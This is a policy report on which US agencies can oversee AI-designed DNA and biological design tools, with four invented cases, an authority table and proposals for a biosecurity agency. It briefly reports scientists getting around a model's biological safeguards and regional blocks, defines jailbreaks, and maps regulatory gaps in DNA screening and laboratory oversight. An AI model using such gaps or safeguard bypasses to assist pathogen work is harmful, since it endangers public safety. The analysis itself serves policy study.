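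The timetable is slow. The team has until June 2027 to finish its framework and until January 2028 to assess DoD's major AI systems (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). A system is "major" if it has at least 500 users a year in DoD and does not serve only research and testing.

If DoD provided a chatbot to 50,000 employees and a protein design tool to 60 scientists at one laboratory, the team would have to assess only the chatbot. Either the design tool's small number of users or its research-only use would exempt it from the mandatory assessment, even though it may be the more dangerous of the two. Basumallik and colleagues also criticize the exclusions, arguing that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. They suggest that Congress ask DoD how it plans to assess such systems.

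The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes a stronger proposal, Section 1654. According to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (June 2026), DoD would have to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models, and could not buy a model inconsistent with it. Section 882 of the same bill would stop certain organizations that work with DoD from giving sensitive synthetic biology information to foreign entities of concern. Neither section had become law by early December 2026, when Congress was still working on the final bill.

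If section 1654 passes, its effect will depend on how much developers want DoD's business. A company that sells one model to everybody might improve its safeguards for all customers to keep a military contract, or it could build a special version for DoD and leave the public version unchanged. The developer of a free open-weight tool has no contract to lose, and a DoD scientist's download of such a tool may not count as a purchase.

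DoD, like NIH, would have mixed motives. Its scientists need capable models to design antidotes and detectors, and a model that refuses to discuss toxins would be little use to them. The framework would probably need exceptions for defensive work, with strict limits on who could use the less restricted models.

DoD officials are under pressure to buy AI quickly as well. Basumallik and colleagues quote the phrase "speed wins" from a January 2026 strategy memo by Secretary Pete Hegseth. In June, a presidential memorandum gave the department 120 days to update its purchasing rules so it could adopt the most advanced models rapidly. A legal ban would let DoD's biosecurity staff do more than advise against a popular model that failed their tests.

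Nabi proposes going beyond purchasing by having the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious technology research for DoD, evaluate powerful biological design tools before their release. DARPA has the technical skill, but it would need Congress to give it the power to make civilian developers submit their tools. Many university biologists would also be uneasy about military officials reviewing their software.

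### Other bodies with a role

Several other parts of the government have powers or expertise that these three departments lack.

| Body | Role in relation to AI-designed DNA |
|---|---|
| Department of Commerce | Licenses exports, writes DNA screening standards and tests AI models whose developers agree to it |
| Department of Agriculture | Shares the Select Agent Program with HHS and protects livestock and crops from disease |
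| Department of Energy | Runs national laboratories with biological expertise and powerful computers, but doesn't regulate private developers |
| FBI | Investigates biological weapons crimes, receives reports of suspicious DNA orders and vets people who want access to select agents |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Writes research and screening policies for the whole government, but relies on the funding agencies to enforce them |

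## Overlaps and gaps: four cases followed through the agencies

Most AI design projects involve subjects that more than one of these bodies covers, but that does not mean any of them has power over the project. Four invented cases illustrate this. In the first, a university laboratory with an NIH grant designs a modified virus and plans to make it. In the second, a company with private investors orders designed DNA from a supplier that has no federally funded customers. In the third, a developer publishes an open-weight genome model and makes no DNA. In the fourth, a DoD contractor with foreign staff uses a general-purpose model to run biological design tools.

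Each project can have six stages: data, AI model, design file, DNA order, laboratory work and export. The cases assume that both 2026 policies are fully in force, which won't be true until October 2027. They also assume everyone has a peaceful purpose. If somebody is building a weapon, the criminal statute can apply at any stage and the FBI can investigate, whoever funds the project.

### The university laboratory

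Suppose the virus infects people but isn't a select agent, and the team wants to know whether certain mutations would help it escape a vaccine.

The team starts with public virus sequences, which it can use to train a model without anyone's permission. NIH already restricts some biological data, mainly to protect patients' privacy. Researchers must sign agreements and get a committee's approval to use sensitive human records in its Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, and the most sensitive records never leave a secure cloud system. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends extending these controls to more of the data used in AI training.

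No agency has to approve the team's choice of model. The design file could still be restricted, despite the exemption for computational work, because the team also proposes to make the virus. The research might therefore count as potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which requires a risk mitigation plan. Under the U.S. Government policy, that plan can include strict cybersecurity, limits on sharing information and notice to journals before the team submits a paper. NIH can make these precautions a condition of the grant, so they would protect the file as well as the virus.

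When the team orders its DNA, NIST verifies the screening service. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, HHS keeps the public list of certified suppliers in coordination with USDA. NIH enforces the requirement to buy from suppliers on that list, and the FBI receives reports of flagged orders.

The university's own committees, the government-wide review board and NIH must all consider the laboratory work. The project could not start in December 2026, because the suspension of such research was still in force while agencies set up the new system. If the original virus were a select agent, the laboratory would also need to register with CDC or USDA. The research policy does not change the select agent or export rules, so approval from the board would not replace a registration or an export licence.

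If the team wants to send the virus's DNA abroad, Commerce may require a licence. If a foreign laboratory will do part of the funded work, NIH must also check that its safety oversight meets US standards, consulting the State Department where appropriate. All this is a lot for one university to manage. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt, the MIT screening advocate, expects the DNA purchasing rules alone to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers.

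### The private company

The company uses a free design tool to create a protein unlike any listed toxin. The company has never taken federal money. No agency has authority over its data, model or design file.

Its supplier isn't certified and doesn't need to be, because none of the supplier's customers has to buy from the certified list. The HHS guidance of 2023 advises all suppliers to screen orders, but a supplier can ignore it. The new policy will eventually supersede the relevant parts of that guidance, according to the CITI Program. If those parts include the advice to suppliers with only private customers, those suppliers will have little guidance left except the policy's general encouragement to screen everyone.

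Even a careful supplier might not object to the order, because the company's protein has no listed relative. In 2017 Canadian researchers reconstructed an infectious horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments made by a commercial supplier that screened its orders. The Belfer Center suggests that the fragments may not have been distinctive enough to prompt a closer look, since horsepox shares much of its genome with other poxviruses.

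If the company made the DNA itself on a benchtop synthesizer, the new policy's restrictions on these machines would not apply to it either. Export controls cover only machines that can make continuous strands of more than 1,500 letters with an error rate below 5%, which most benchtop models on the market can't do.

The company could then pay a contract laboratory to test the protein. Contract research organizations did about $92 billion of business in 2025, and some of them run cloud laboratories for remote customers. Federal biosafety-level requirements don't apply to these laboratories unless they receive federal money, and no uniform rule requires them to check their customers' identities or whether an experiment is dangerous. Workplace safety law protects their staff, and some contract work, such as clinical trials, is heavily regulated, but neither kind of regulation would require anyone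 to check whether the protein could be used as a weapon.

The select agent rules would apply only if the protein counted as a listed toxin. Commerce would require an export licence for the protein or its DNA only if either were on the control list, or if the company knew the buyer intended a weapons-related use.

### The open-weight developer

The developer is a small non-profit group with no federal funding. It trains its genome model on public data, including virus sequences.

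Commerce has tried to control the production of AI training data abroad. In January 2025 it restricted exports of high-parameter flow cytometers and certain mass spectrometers, laboratory instruments that measure cells and proteins in great detail. FDD (2025), a think tank, explains that these instruments produce high-quality data for training AI systems that design biological products. The rule may slow a foreign competitor, but it doesn't affect an American developer using existing data. The Belfer Center found no government-wide framework for judging whether a biological training dataset is dangerous.

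CAISI could test the model before release if it knew about the model and the developer agreed, but even specialists have trouble keeping track of these tools. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) traced 42 protein engineering models to US institutions using databases from the research group Epoch AI. Newer versions of RFdiffusion appeared in the specialist database but not in Epoch's general one, and ProteinMPNN, one of the best-known design tools, was missing altogether. A government office that relied on a general register of AI models would probably overlook the tools that matter most here.

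The developer could add its own safeguards, but the Belfer Center cites an estimate that only 3% of biological models have any. The team behind Evo 1, an earlier genome model, left some virus data out of the model's training, but other researchers trained the published model on the missing data and greatly improved its predictions about traits such as virulence. Scientists may also resist restrictions on access. When Google DeepMind released its protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 only through a website, scientific leaders protested in an open letter. Within six months the company had published the code and offered the weights to academic researchers on request.

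The developer's users, rather than the developer, write the design files, place the orders and run the laboratories, and the rules that apply to them depend on who they are. If the private company in the previous case used this developer's model, neither organization would need federal permission or have to tell the government what it was doing at any stage from the training data to the laboratory test.

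Commerce might be able to use export law to intervene before publication. Afterwards, the exemption for published material would probably protect the developer. Biology has no rule comparable to the one for nuclear weapons, under which information about how to design a weapon is classified from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

### The DoD contractor

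The contractor is designing an antidote to a nerve toxin for DoD. Its engineers work in the United States, but several are citizens of other countries. The engineers use a company's general-purpose model, which runs specialised design tools for them.

DoD can specify in the contract which data the engineers may use, how they must protect it and which models they may work with. Its official framework for assessing AI models isn't due until June 2027, but a contracting officer doesn't have to wait for it. The model's developer also has duties under California law, and it has its own safeguards and limits on where people can use the model. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around its biological safeguards, including some meant to block users in certain regions. Anthropic did not say that the scientists intended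 any harm.

Commerce becomes involved much earlier than usual when the project has foreign staff. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even within the United States. An article in Lawfare makes this point about foreign biosecurity experts working in San Francisco. If the contractor's design file contains controlled technology for making a listed toxin, the contractor may need a licence before some of its own engineers can open the file, depending partly on their nationality.

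The 2026 research policy differs from the export rules on foreign staff. It applies to contracts and to "Other Transactions", which are agreements outside the normal purchasing rules, so it covers the contractor even without a grant. But its ban on working with entities of concern applies only to research abroad, so engineers in Ohio don't trigger it, whatever their nationality. An employee could therefore need an export licence to read a file even if their work raises no problem under the research policy.

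The contractor probably has to order DNA from a certified supplier, because DoD is paying for life-science research. A further rule may apply if the customer is one of DoD's intelligence agencies. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring intelligence community procurement of domestic United States production of synthetic DNA* calls for a policy under which intelligence agencies can buy products made with synthetic DNA only if significant processing takes place in the United States and nearly all the components come from there or from an allied country. The provision doesn't require anyone to check what the DNA sequence does.

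If the laboratory work might make the toxin more dangerous, the review board must consider it. After consulting the White House science office and the national security adviser, DoD can ask for a faster review if the work is critical to national security and its potential benefits exceed its risks. If the contractor later ships the antidote or its DNA abroad, Commerce may require a licence. The State Department, which controls exports of military technology, may require one instead if the product was developed specifically for military use.

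### Authority at each stage

The table shows which bodies have authority in each case. "Binds" means the organization can face a penalty, or lose money or a contract, if it disobeys.

| Stage | University with NIH grant | Private company | Open-weight developer | DoD contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | NIH could set a funding condition, but has none for virus data | None | None | DoD, contract terms: binds. Commerce, export control: binds for controlled technology |
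| Model | None | None | CAISI, voluntary testing: does not bind | DoD, contract terms: binds. Commerce, export control: binds if it issues a special order |
| Design file | NIH, funding condition: binds if the project needs a risk plan | None | No file | DoD, contract terms: binds. Commerce, export control: binds for controlled technology |
| DNA order | NIH, funding condition: binds | HHS, guidance: does not bind | No order | DoD, funding condition: binds |
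| Laboratory work | NIH, funding condition: binds. CDC or USDA, registration: binds for listed agents | CDC or USDA, registration: binds for listed agents | No laboratory work | DoD, funding condition: binds. CDC or USDA, registration: binds for listed agents |
| Export | Commerce, licence: binds for listed items | Commerce, licence: binds for listed items | Commerce, export control: uncertain before publication, mostly exempt afterwards | Commerce or State, licence: binds for listed items |

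Almost every binding rule in the four cases applies because the government is paying, the item is on a list, or the project involves another country. None depends on how dangerous an AI model is. The private company avoids nearly all of these rules by using its own money, avoiding listed items and selling only to Americans.

Overlap is greatest in the contractor's case. DoD and Commerce can both set terms for the same design file, DoD to protect its research and Commerce to keep controlled technology from foreign governments. If all the engineers were American, Commerce would have no say over the file until somebody sent it abroad. At the university, most of the overlap comes when the team orders the DNA and when it makes the virus.

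CAISI, HHS and the White House can give advice where they can't compel anyone. CAISI can tell the developer that its model is dangerous, and HHS can advise the company's supplier to screen. The White House group on AI and biology is supposed to monitor computational research, but it can't stop any. DHS doesn't appear in the table, although its officers may inspect a package at the border. It can study these risks and warn other agencies, but it has no authority over any of the six stages inside the country.

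### Missing law or poor communication?

One way to tell a gap in the law from a communication problem between agencies is to ask whether any official involved could act if they all knew what the others know. If none could, the agencies lack the legal authority to act.

The company's DNA order fails this test because the necessary law does not exist. If the supplier becomes worried and calls the FBI, which then tells HHS, NIST and DHS, the FBI can look for evidence of a hostile purpose. But none of the four agencies can make the supplier screen its next order or require the company to explain its research. The open-weight model has the same problem. Even if experts at CAISI, NIH and DHS all agreed that it was too dangerous to publish, they could only ask the developer to wait while Commerce decided whether to risk an untested export order.

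Most of the university's problems are different, because NIH already has the power to stop the work but might lack information. The research policy lets law enforcement, intelligence and defence agencies and the State Department share what they know with the review board. This is sensible, but it helps only with projects that reach the board, and it doesn't ensure that NIH hears if a DNA order is flagged to the FBI a year later.

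The list of certified suppliers could cause similar trouble. If NIST finds in a test that a supplier is failing to catch dangerous orders, HHS needs to know quickly, because universities will otherwise keep buying from that supplier in good faith. The two agencies could solve this without a new law, using a shared database and a deadline.

One agency's rules can also hinder another's work, even within the same department. CAISI and the office that licenses exports are both part of Commerce. CAISI wants experts to test whether AI models can help with dangerous biology, and many of the best experts are foreign. The *Science* study that exposed the weaknesses in DNA screening, for example, had authors in the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The Lawfare article warns that export controls could obstruct such testing, and asks the executive branch to clarify how evaluators can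 comply. Guidance could provide most of that clarity, though the article also calls for some targeted changes to the regulations.

Some cases combine both problems. Suppose a donor pays for another risky experiment at the same university. The university reports yearly to its main federal funder, which passes the information to the White House in its own annual report. Another agency that funds the university might learn about the experiment very late, if at all. Faster reporting would help, but it would not give anyone the power to stop the experiment.

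Conversely, better information can make an existing power useful. If the private company found that its protein was extremely poisonous and told HHS, the department could propose adding it to the select agent list. The company has no duty to tell HHS, and the listing could take years. But HHS has the statutory authority to act, so this part of the gap is smaller than it first appears.

### Published mappings of the same rules

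The Federation of American Scientists calls the underlying problem the "streetlight effect", after the habit of searching where the light is best. It argues that each part of the US system recognizes and acts on only the concerns its existing tools can address, and gives four examples. The NIH Guidelines set conditions only for institutions with federal funding. The Select Agent Program covers a short list of pathogens. Commerce's export office can deal only with concerns that export controls can address. US law on biological weapons focuses on states and on the intention to make weapons, which leaves out civilian research that someone else might misuse.

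This describes the private company and the open-weight developer very well. The federation's point about weapons law is only half right. The law does depend on intention and doesn't help with peaceful research, but the US statute applies to any individual as well as to people helping foreign states.

The claim about export controls also needs some qualification. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, an online post by a lawyer, argues nearly the opposite, that the export office may have significant power to reduce risks from biotechnology. Commerce's June 2026 order against Anthropic partly supports this view, because it shows that agencies can sometimes stretch their powers to address a threat they care about. But they do so unpredictably, and so far they haven't done it for a biological design tool.

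The streetlight effect also explains gaps better than overlaps. In the contractor's case, DoD and Commerce both have tools that apply to the file, and the difficulty is reconciling their instructions. The 2026 research policy complicates the argument too, because it replaced the old list of agents with a risk-based test and requires universities to review their privately funded work. The policy also acknowledges that grants, its main tool, can't control everything.

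Manlangit and colleagues examined 14 US policies and laws that might apply to AI protein design and found none with an enforceable trigger before someone makes physical material. They wrote the paper at a hackathon in April 2026, without independent legal review, and it came out before both of the 2026 policies. Its main finding still holds for domestic work by private developers, because the research policy exempts purely computational work and the screening policy applies only once someone orders DNA.

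The claim is too strong for the other two cases. A university's risk plan can restrict a design file before anyone makes the virus, and the contractor may need an export licence for a file that exists only on a computer. Manlangit and colleagues considered export controls but concentrated on model weights and general design software. They are probably right that the control list doesn't clearly cover those.

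The Belfer Center's account agrees with most of the table, particularly on private research and cloud laboratories. It appeared in August 2026 but still described the new research policy as unpublished. For federally funded buyers, the November screening policy has since addressed some of its criticisms about short sequences and benchtop machines. The account also says that developing a listed agent without authorization is a federal crime but developing a novel pathogen is not. That is true under the select agent rules, but developing a novel pathogen as a weapon is also a crime.

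The basic pattern predates these papers. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) described a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance that varied with the type of experiment and the biological agent. The two 2026 policies have made the funding conditions much stricter but haven't changed that mixture for people who don't take federal money.

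### Where lawyers could disagree

Several entries in the table depend on questions that no court or agency has clearly answered. One is when a university's design becomes a plan to make something. A team could apply for a grant only to design the virus, then decide later whether to seek money to make it. The first proposal looks exempt, but the policy includes bioinformatics in its definition of life-science research and directs institutions to evaluate all such research continuously. A cautious university lawyer might want the team to assess the design project from the start, particularly if everyone in the laboratory expects to make the virus later.

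The policy also says that the serious harm it aims to prevent "could include an information hazard", meaning harm from the spread of knowledge. A funding agency could use this phrase to justify more control over designs and results. An institution could reply that a file is not a biological agent. The institution probably has the better argument unless the project goes beyond computer work, in which case the agency probably does.

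Export law may treat identical files differently. The rules generally exempt technology that comes from research the scientists are free to publish. A university can often rely on this exemption, but a contractor could lose it if its DoD contract restricts publication. It is also unclear who is responsible when the general-purpose model writes a controlled design and shows it to a foreign engineer. The contractor is the more obvious answer, because it hired the engineer, chose the task and knows everyone's nationality. The company that runs the model may know none of this, although its computers produced the file.

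The open-weight developer faces a different uncertainty. Export rules restrict what Americans may do to support biological weapons programs abroad, even when they don't supply a controlled item. Durrani (2026) built a prototype tool to help researchers work through these rules, and it flags this liability. A developer who knowingly helps a weapons program clearly risks breaking the rules, but it is much less clear how much a developer has to know about its foreign users before ordinary technical support, such as fixing a bug one of them reported, becomes a violation. Durrani argues that this kind of obscurity discourages legitimate research while still leaving gaps for accidental misuse.

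## Better coordination or a single biosecurity agency

Several expert groups have proposed a single federal agency for biosecurity because the current rules are so hard to follow. Others would keep the present agencies and have the White House coordinate them better. Either approach could fix some of the communication problems between departments, but neither would by itself give any agency power over a private developer's design tool, because no agency now has that power in general.

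### How the White House coordinates biodefense

Three White House bodies have formal roles in this work. The National Security Council (NSC) advises the president and coordinates departments on security matters, including biological weapons. OSTP writes the policies on research and DNA screening. The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created in 2022, is supposed to lead on outbreaks.

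The departments have also had a common strategy since 2018, when the Trump administration's *Statement on the National Biodefense Strategy* promised a more "efficient, coordinated, and accountable" system. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases Strategy to Boost US Biodefense Enterprise* reports that the president put the HHS secretary in charge of carrying out the strategy and authorized a cabinet-level steering committee.

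President Biden issued a new version of the National Biodefense Strategy in October 2022. According to HSToday's *New National Biodefense Strategy Lays Out Steps for Agencies*, it covered work from detecting threats and securing laboratories to recovering from an attack. Nabi counts five goals spread over fifteen agencies. The strategy's best-known targets are for outbreaks, such as producing a test within 30 days and a vaccine within 100. Nabi objects that these targets are based on a natural pathogen, although an attacker with AI tools might design one to defeat the tests and vaccines.

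No successor to the 2022 document appears to have been published. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* still urged the administration to revise it.

The White House has also lost many of the people who coordinated this work. As many as 30 staff members worked on biological security there by the end of the Biden administration, according to anonymous former officials in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). After President Trump returned to office, the team shrank quickly, and at times nobody worked exclusively on biosecurity. The stand-ins included two CIA employees who knew little about the subject, someone from the research organization Rand who worked part-time, and a junior fellow without a security clearance.

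Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* reported that departures in summer 2025 left the White House with no senior official for pandemic preparedness, biosecurity or biodefense. The White House revived its pandemic office in spring 2026, when Ebola was spreading in Africa. In April, a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (2026), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, still listed the White House's central coordinating function among the institutions that had stood down.

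The administration has a partial defence. A White House official told The Washington Post that the Biden-era screening policy was inadequate and technically limited despite the large staff behind it. The Atlantic Council also thinks the reorganization made some sense, because a separate pandemic office had split pandemic work from the rest of biodefense, which the NSC handles. But it criticizes the cuts for leaving too few officials to handle a biological emergency.

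GAO had found weaknesses well before these cuts. In February 2020 it reviewed the 2018 strategy and found that the agencies had no clear process for making joint decisions, including how to use money and staff that belonged to different departments. In August 2021 it reported that HHS, DHS, DoD and USDA had all learned of problems through exercises and real incidents, but did not routinely study the results together to find out why the same problems recurred.

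In both reports, GAO recommended better joint procedures rather than a merger. Its findings are good evidence that the departments struggle to act together, but they mostly concern preparing for outbreaks and attacks and offer little guidance on who should control a DNA design before anyone makes it.

### The October 2026 AI task force

President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its purposes include preventing "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

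So far, the task force's biological remit is only to study the subject. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of AI risk, including "biosecurity and dual-use applications" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force has 120 days for its work, until about 12 February 2027.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). A company could presumably use it to report a jailbreak that made its chatbot help with a pathogen, but a university group that publishes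 a free design tool has no such safeguards, so it would have no jailbreaks to report.

The task force also adds to the coordination problem. The July 2026 research policy had already promised an interagency group on AI and biology. In August, the Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer noted reports of another White House initiative, involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official. Unless someone divides the work among these three efforts, their staff may ask the same few experts for the same advice.

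### Proposals for better coordination

The Atlantic Council would put the national security adviser in charge of biodefense and give the NSC more staff to work on it. A working group whose report appears in The Republic of Agora (2026) would go further by giving a senior NSC directorate "budget integration authority". This addresses GAO's 2020 finding more directly, because a coordinator with a say over budgets can press a reluctant department to pay for a shared database, which is hard for one who can only call meetings.

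The Belfer Center proposes a dedicated biosecurity team in HHS to coordinate work across the government. It also proposes designating biotechnology as a critical infrastructure sector and making DHS, DoD and HHS jointly responsible for sharing threat information with companies. Joint responsibility would use each department's expertise, but companies might not know which one to contact.

Some useful coordination would not require a new office. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI developers need biological threat information from the government to build good safeguards, and agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand what those models can do. Officials can arrange much of this exchange under existing law.

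These proposals would help when an agency has the authority to act but lacks information. For example, an NSC official could insist that the FBI tell NIH when a screener flags a grant recipient's DNA order. But the official could not make a supplier with only private customers screen orders.

### The case for a single agency

The argument for consolidation has three premises:

1. Authority over biosecurity is scattered among many agencies.
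2. The scatter causes delays and gaps.
3. One body with responsibility for the whole subject would act faster and close the gaps.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology made this case to Congress in 2025. It found that many agencies with biosecurity duties treat the work as peripheral to their main missions and have little incentive to do it. It also criticized the government for taking 13 years to update its guidance on DNA orders and 10 years to modernize the rules on dual-use research. The commission considered leaving each agency to improve its own measures, as HHS and DHS had proposed in December 2024, and concluded that this would not solve the problem.

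Its Recommendation 4.4A asks Congress to direct the executive branch to make biotechnology research safer, and suggests a new entity as one way to do so. The entity would look for emerging risks, fund research on safety tools, spread good practice, consolidate and oversee policy, and work with other countries. In its policy role, it would immediately begin modernizing the Select Agent Program and enforcing DNA screening, then gradually update other policies. It would also license laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two highest levels of containment.

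The commission suggests housing this entity in the Department of Commerce, which promotes innovation, sets standards through NIST and has security experience. However, a department charged with promoting an industry may be reluctant to restrict it. That concern is one reason Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

An earlier, more detailed plan avoids that problem by making the agency independent. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* (Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz, 2024) proposes a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency with no role in funding risky biology. The agency would take over the Select Agent Program and import permits (from CDC and USDA), the rules on shipping infectious substances (from the Department of Transportation), and the oversight of laboratory animals (from NIH and USDA). It would also keep a national register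 of high-containment laboratories and run a whistleblower hotline.

Gillum and colleagues designed the agency around five elements of good oversight that GAO identified in 2017: independence, the ability to perform reviews, technical expertise, transparency and the authority to enforce. No existing body has all five. NIH has the expertise but funds the research it reviews. CDC can enforce the select agent rules but runs laboratories subject to them. CAISI is not responsible for the models it tests, but it has no enforcement power.

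The Federation of American Scientists takes a different approach in its 2026 briefing paper. It sets seven requirements that any solution must meet and leaves open where in government the new body should sit:

1. Officials identify a concern before choosing a tool to deal with it.
2. Several sectors take part in judging risk, so that no one sector dominates.
3. Oversight covers all research, including private research, cloud laboratories and AI-enabled design.
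4. The body can create new kinds of rules and tools, as well as coordinate existing ones.
5. It can test a rule on a small scale before applying it widely.
6. It is responsible for seeing that a solution actually takes effect.
7. It revises its rules regularly, as a software company updates a program.

The first requirement responds to the federation's complaint that agencies notice only problems their current tools can handle. The fifth is unusual for a regulator and quite attractive for overseeing AI. For instance, officials could ask ten volunteer developers to follow a draft rule on managed access for a year, then check whether the rule stopped suspicious users or only delayed students.

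### Section 6 of S. 3741

The Senate bill on DNA screening, S. 3741, contains the first legislative step towards consolidation. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) says the commission's recommendation partly inspired the bill. Section 3 describes mandatory screening as a stopgap while the government works out a comprehensive strategy.

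Section 6 gives that task to OSTP. Within 90 days of enactment, OSTP would have to list every federal biosecurity power and program, identify overlaps and gaps, ask industry and universities about their difficulties, and write a plan for improvement. Within another 90 days, it would have to report to Congress and start carrying out the plan.

The bill is somewhat inconsistent about how open the question of consolidation is. The assessment must evaluate how consolidation "should be implemented", which assumes that some consolidation is a good idea. But the report must then advise whether any of the powers belong in a common body, and whether that would require creating a new agency.

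OSTP could act only under existing law. It could persuade departments to share a form or a database, but it could not move the Select Agent Program to Commerce, because the 2002 Act gives the program to HHS and USDA. It also could not require private developers to test their models. For those steps, section 6 provides only for a recommendation that a later Congress would have to adopt.

The table compares the proposals by their effect on private organizations, where the present gaps are largest.

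| Proposal | Form | Private laboratories and suppliers | Developers of design tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | New entity, probably in Commerce | Enforced DNA screening and licences for high-containment laboratories | No specific power, but help for other agencies with policies on biological algorithms and data |
| Gillum and colleagues | Independent agency | Oversight of research whoever funds it, if Congress grants the power | Assessment of computational experiments and options for managing them |
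| Federation of American Scientists | Any body that meets seven requirements | Full coverage | Coverage of AI-enabled design, with no draft statute |
| S. 3741, section 6 | White House study and plan | No new power | No new power |
| Belfer Center | Mainly existing agencies with new powers | Rules for all laboratories, according to risk | Mandatory testing before release, above set thresholds |

The Belfer Center's plan has the most specific rules for AI developers and does not depend on a merger. A federal body such as CAISI would set standards for testing advanced models, with thresholds based on both computing power and biological capability. The capability threshold matters for design tools because many of them are too small to reach a computing threshold.

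### Does scattered authority cause delay?

The first premise is broadly true. S. 3741 describes biosecurity powers as "spread among multiple agencies". But the usual count of fifteen agencies overstates how many a single project deals with, because it includes bodies that protect crops or treat patients. A university with an NIH grant may deal with three or four federal agencies over an AI-designed virus, and a private company may deal with none.

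The evidence that splitting oversight among agencies causes delay is weaker. One of the commission's two main examples is the 13-year wait for new guidance on DNA orders, but that involved a single department, HHS, which published both the 2010 and the 2023 versions. HHS also took nine years to add the SARS virus to its own select agent list. The dual-use rules are a better example, because they had to work for research funders across the government.

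The two 2026 policies were a fairly direct test of giving one office the lead. The president told OSTP to replace both sets of rules, and both replacements came out more than ten months late.

Reformers reasonably reply that OSTP is a small office with few specialists left, and that it had to work with the departments that would carry out its policies. A permanent agency with its own staff and legal powers would not have needed to negotiate every clause. But Congress could also give that staff and those powers to an existing agency.

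The Federation of American Scientists estimates that an agency built to its requirements would have introduced DNA screening in 18 months, instead of the two decades that basic oversight has taken. It cites no comparable agency as evidence. OSTP also took 18 months to issue its policy, from the order of 5 May 2025 to 5 November 2026, but that policy covers only recipients of federal money.

Commerce was faster when it already had the power it needed. It proposed and finalized its export control on synthesizer software in less than a year, and it sent its June 2026 letter to Anthropic three days after the models were released. But it sent the letter without review by other agencies, and the letter's legality was soon in dispute. Some of the delay that reformers complain about gives other departments time to point out mistakes.

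A permanent agency might at least preserve expertise when the presidency changes hands. Regulatory agencies usually keep most of their staff through a transition, while White House teams often don't. In the Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, a scientist who worked on biotechnology under Biden and in Trump's first term said that every change of administration disrupts continuity, and that the latest was especially disruptive for biosecurity.

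However, a statute does not guarantee that an office will keep operating. Congress had established the pandemic office by law, but the White House still removed its staff. Congress also agreed to break up DHS's weapons office, which had been formed by a merger and was authorized by statute.

### Would one agency close the gaps?

If Congress moved every existing biosecurity power into one agency and added no new ones, the private company that designed an unlisted toxin could still buy its DNA from a supplier that does no screening. The non-profit developer could still publish its genome model without telling anyone. No mandatory federal framework requires AI developers to evaluate biological risk before release, as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense observed in July 2026, so the merged agency would not inherit one.

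Creating a single agency might weaken some existing powers. NIH can make a university change an experiment because it can withhold the grant. A separate agency could write the conditions, but it would have no grant to withhold unless it also took over the funding of biology. Gillum and colleagues want to keep funding and oversight separate. The agency would therefore have to rely on NIH to enforce its decisions, unless Congress gave it the power to issue fines and licences.

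Gillum and colleagues state that their proposed agency would need new legislation to cover the private sector. They say it would also need new funding, because much of its work is not currently any agency's responsibility. The federation's third requirement would also need new law. The main reformers therefore propose both moving existing powers and creating new ones, and only the new powers would close the gaps.

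Congress could create the new powers without moving existing responsibilities between agencies. The screening sections of S. 3741 would give Commerce binding authority over DNA suppliers. A similar law could let CAISI require tests of the most capable biological design tools. Congress could make either change before agreeing on what to do with laboratory animals or shipping rules.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that piecemeal fixes give "the illusion of progress" while the underlying failures grow. It says the government waits for something to go wrong, gives the problem to whichever agency is convenient, and starts again when a new technology appears. For example, a law on DNA orders would not cover cloud laboratories, and a law on those laboratories would not cover the next technology.

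The argument for a single biosecurity agency is serious because AI has already made several existing rules out of date. Screening laws based on known sequences would have missed many redesigned toxins, and the 2023 computing threshold did not cover small genome models. An agency with a standing duty to look for such problems would probably notice them sooner than a congressional committee.

An agency can notice a problem more easily than it can gain the power to act on it. The federation wants an agency that can design new regulatory tools as needed, but the ruling against CDC's eviction ban suggests that courts may not allow this under a vaguely worded statute. Congress would have to name the activities the agency could regulate, such as publishing certain models or running a laboratory for remote customers, and regulating an activity it left out might require another law.

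A merger would also create new boundaries between agencies. An agency responsible for dangerous research would still have to work with the CDC on outbreaks, the FBI on crime and Commerce on exports, since none of the three proposed bodies would take over all of those functions. Nabi would instead separate work on natural pandemics from work on deliberate attacks, because the two need different kinds of detection, but this would split up people who study the same viruses.

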